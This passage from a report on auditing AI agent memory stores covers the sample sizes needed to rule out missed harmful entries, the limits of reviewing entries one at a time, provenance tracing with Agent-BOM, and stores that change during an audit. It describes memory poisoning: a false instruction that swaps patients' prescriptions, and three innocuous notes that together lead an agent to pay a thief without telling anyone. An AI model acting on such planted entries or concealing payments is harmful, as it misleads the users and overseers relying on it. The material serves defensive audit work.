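They then prove that to rule out m missed entries among N discards, an auditor must read on the order of N/m discards, even if she can choose each entry based on what she has already seen and read everything the search selected. A plain random sample comes within a constant factor of this minimum. A method that relies on risk scores can do better only if the auditor assumes something about where the misses are, and its guarantee is then no better than that assumption.

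For about 10 million discards, the formula in the previous example gives these numbers at 95% confidence:

| Missed entries to rule out | Discards to read without finding a harmful one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 30,000 |
| 100 or more | 295,000 |
| 26 or more | 1.1 million |
| 10 or more | 2.6 million |
| Any at all | 9.5 million |

The third row corresponds to a recall of 80%. Suppose the search has found all 100 harmful entries. To prove that recall is at least 80%, the auditor must rule out more than 25 missed entries, which requires checking a sample of about 1.1 million discards.

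The guarantee holds only if the auditor chooses the search and the rule for testing it before she sees any labels from the audit sample. It no longer holds if she finds a missed entry, improves the search and retests it on the same sample. She may compare several cutoffs on a single sample if she has listed them in advance and each one includes every entry the previous one did.

The calculation also assumes that whoever reads the sample recognizes every harmful entry in it. Mohl and colleagues calculated that a perfect reader needs to see about 59 transcripts without a flaw to show that fewer than 5% have one, while a reader who catches half of the flaws needs about 120. Likewise, a reader who catches half of the harmful entries would need to read about 590,000 entries instead of the 295,000 in the table. An auditor might have a language model read that many, but if the same model did the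 original search, it will probably miss the same entries again, and the sample will appear to confirm that the search was complete.

### Harm that no single entry contains

Each of these methods classifies entries as harmful or harmless in isolation. Lawyers can usually code emails one at a time because an email means much the same to whoever reads it next, but a memory entry can look harmless until an agent retrieves it for a particular task.

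Liu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to look up one patient's prescriptions under another patient's name because the data is supposedly stored there. The instruction looks routine, and a coder could not tell that it was false without checking the medical records. An agent that followed it could give a doctor the wrong patient's prescriptions.

Harm can also be spread over several entries. Suppose an agent's memory contains three: a supplier has a new bank account, the supplier's invoices are approved in advance, and the finance team should not be troubled with approved payments. Each might be reasonable in some company, but an agent that retrieves all three may send money to a thief without telling anyone. A careful coder could mark all three harmless, and a larger sample would not correct that. She can't check every combination either, because 10 million entries form about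 50 trillion pairs.

A log may show that an agent deleted a file, but not whether a user asked for this or a poisoned memory entry from an earlier session led to it. In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore want auditors to trace paths through an agent's records instead of examining each record separately. Their system, Agent-BOM, builds one network from an agent's inputs, memory entries, reasoning, actions and messages to other agents. The auditor starts at a suspicious point, traces it back to its source and forward to its effects, and then checks, for example, whether anyone had authorized the action.

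Li and colleagues used the system to reconstruct four staged attacks, including one that planted an entry in one session and took effect in another. This is useful evidence that an auditor can explain an attack once she knows where to start, but reconstructing known attacks does not measure how many unknown ones she would miss.

An auditor could instead randomly sample occasions on which an agent used its memory. For each one, she would read the request, all the entries the agent retrieved and what it did next, so she would see the three notes about the supplier together, as the agent did. She would need a record of which entries the agent retrieved, and Tan and colleagues note that operators don't always keep one. Without one, she can try to repeat the retrieval, but she may get different entries if the store has changed. She would also miss dangerous combinations that no agent has retrieved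 yet, and harmful occasions may be as rare as harmful entries.

### A store that changes during the audit

A coverage audit applies to a fixed collection. Suppose the company's agents save 50,000 new entries a day, and reading the sample of 295,000 takes a month. By the time the auditor reports, the store contains 1.5 million new entries that her sample could not have included.

Harmful entries can multiply in the meantime. Liu and colleagues describe a loop in which an agent takes a harmful action, receives no correction, treats the result as a success and saves it as an example to follow. One bad entry could become a group of similar entries that support each other, and MemAudit failed on such groups. Defences that run during the audit cause a different problem. Liu and colleagues' method leaves a suspicious entry in place but makes the agent less likely to retrieve it, so the entry's influence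 can change while its text stays the same.

The auditor can freeze a copy of the store, draw her sample from that, and treat everything written later as a new collection. The new collection is much smaller, but auditing it requires almost as much reading. To rule out the same rate of harm as before, which would be 15 harmful entries in the new collection's 1.5 million, she has to read about 272,000 entries, and about as many again the next month.
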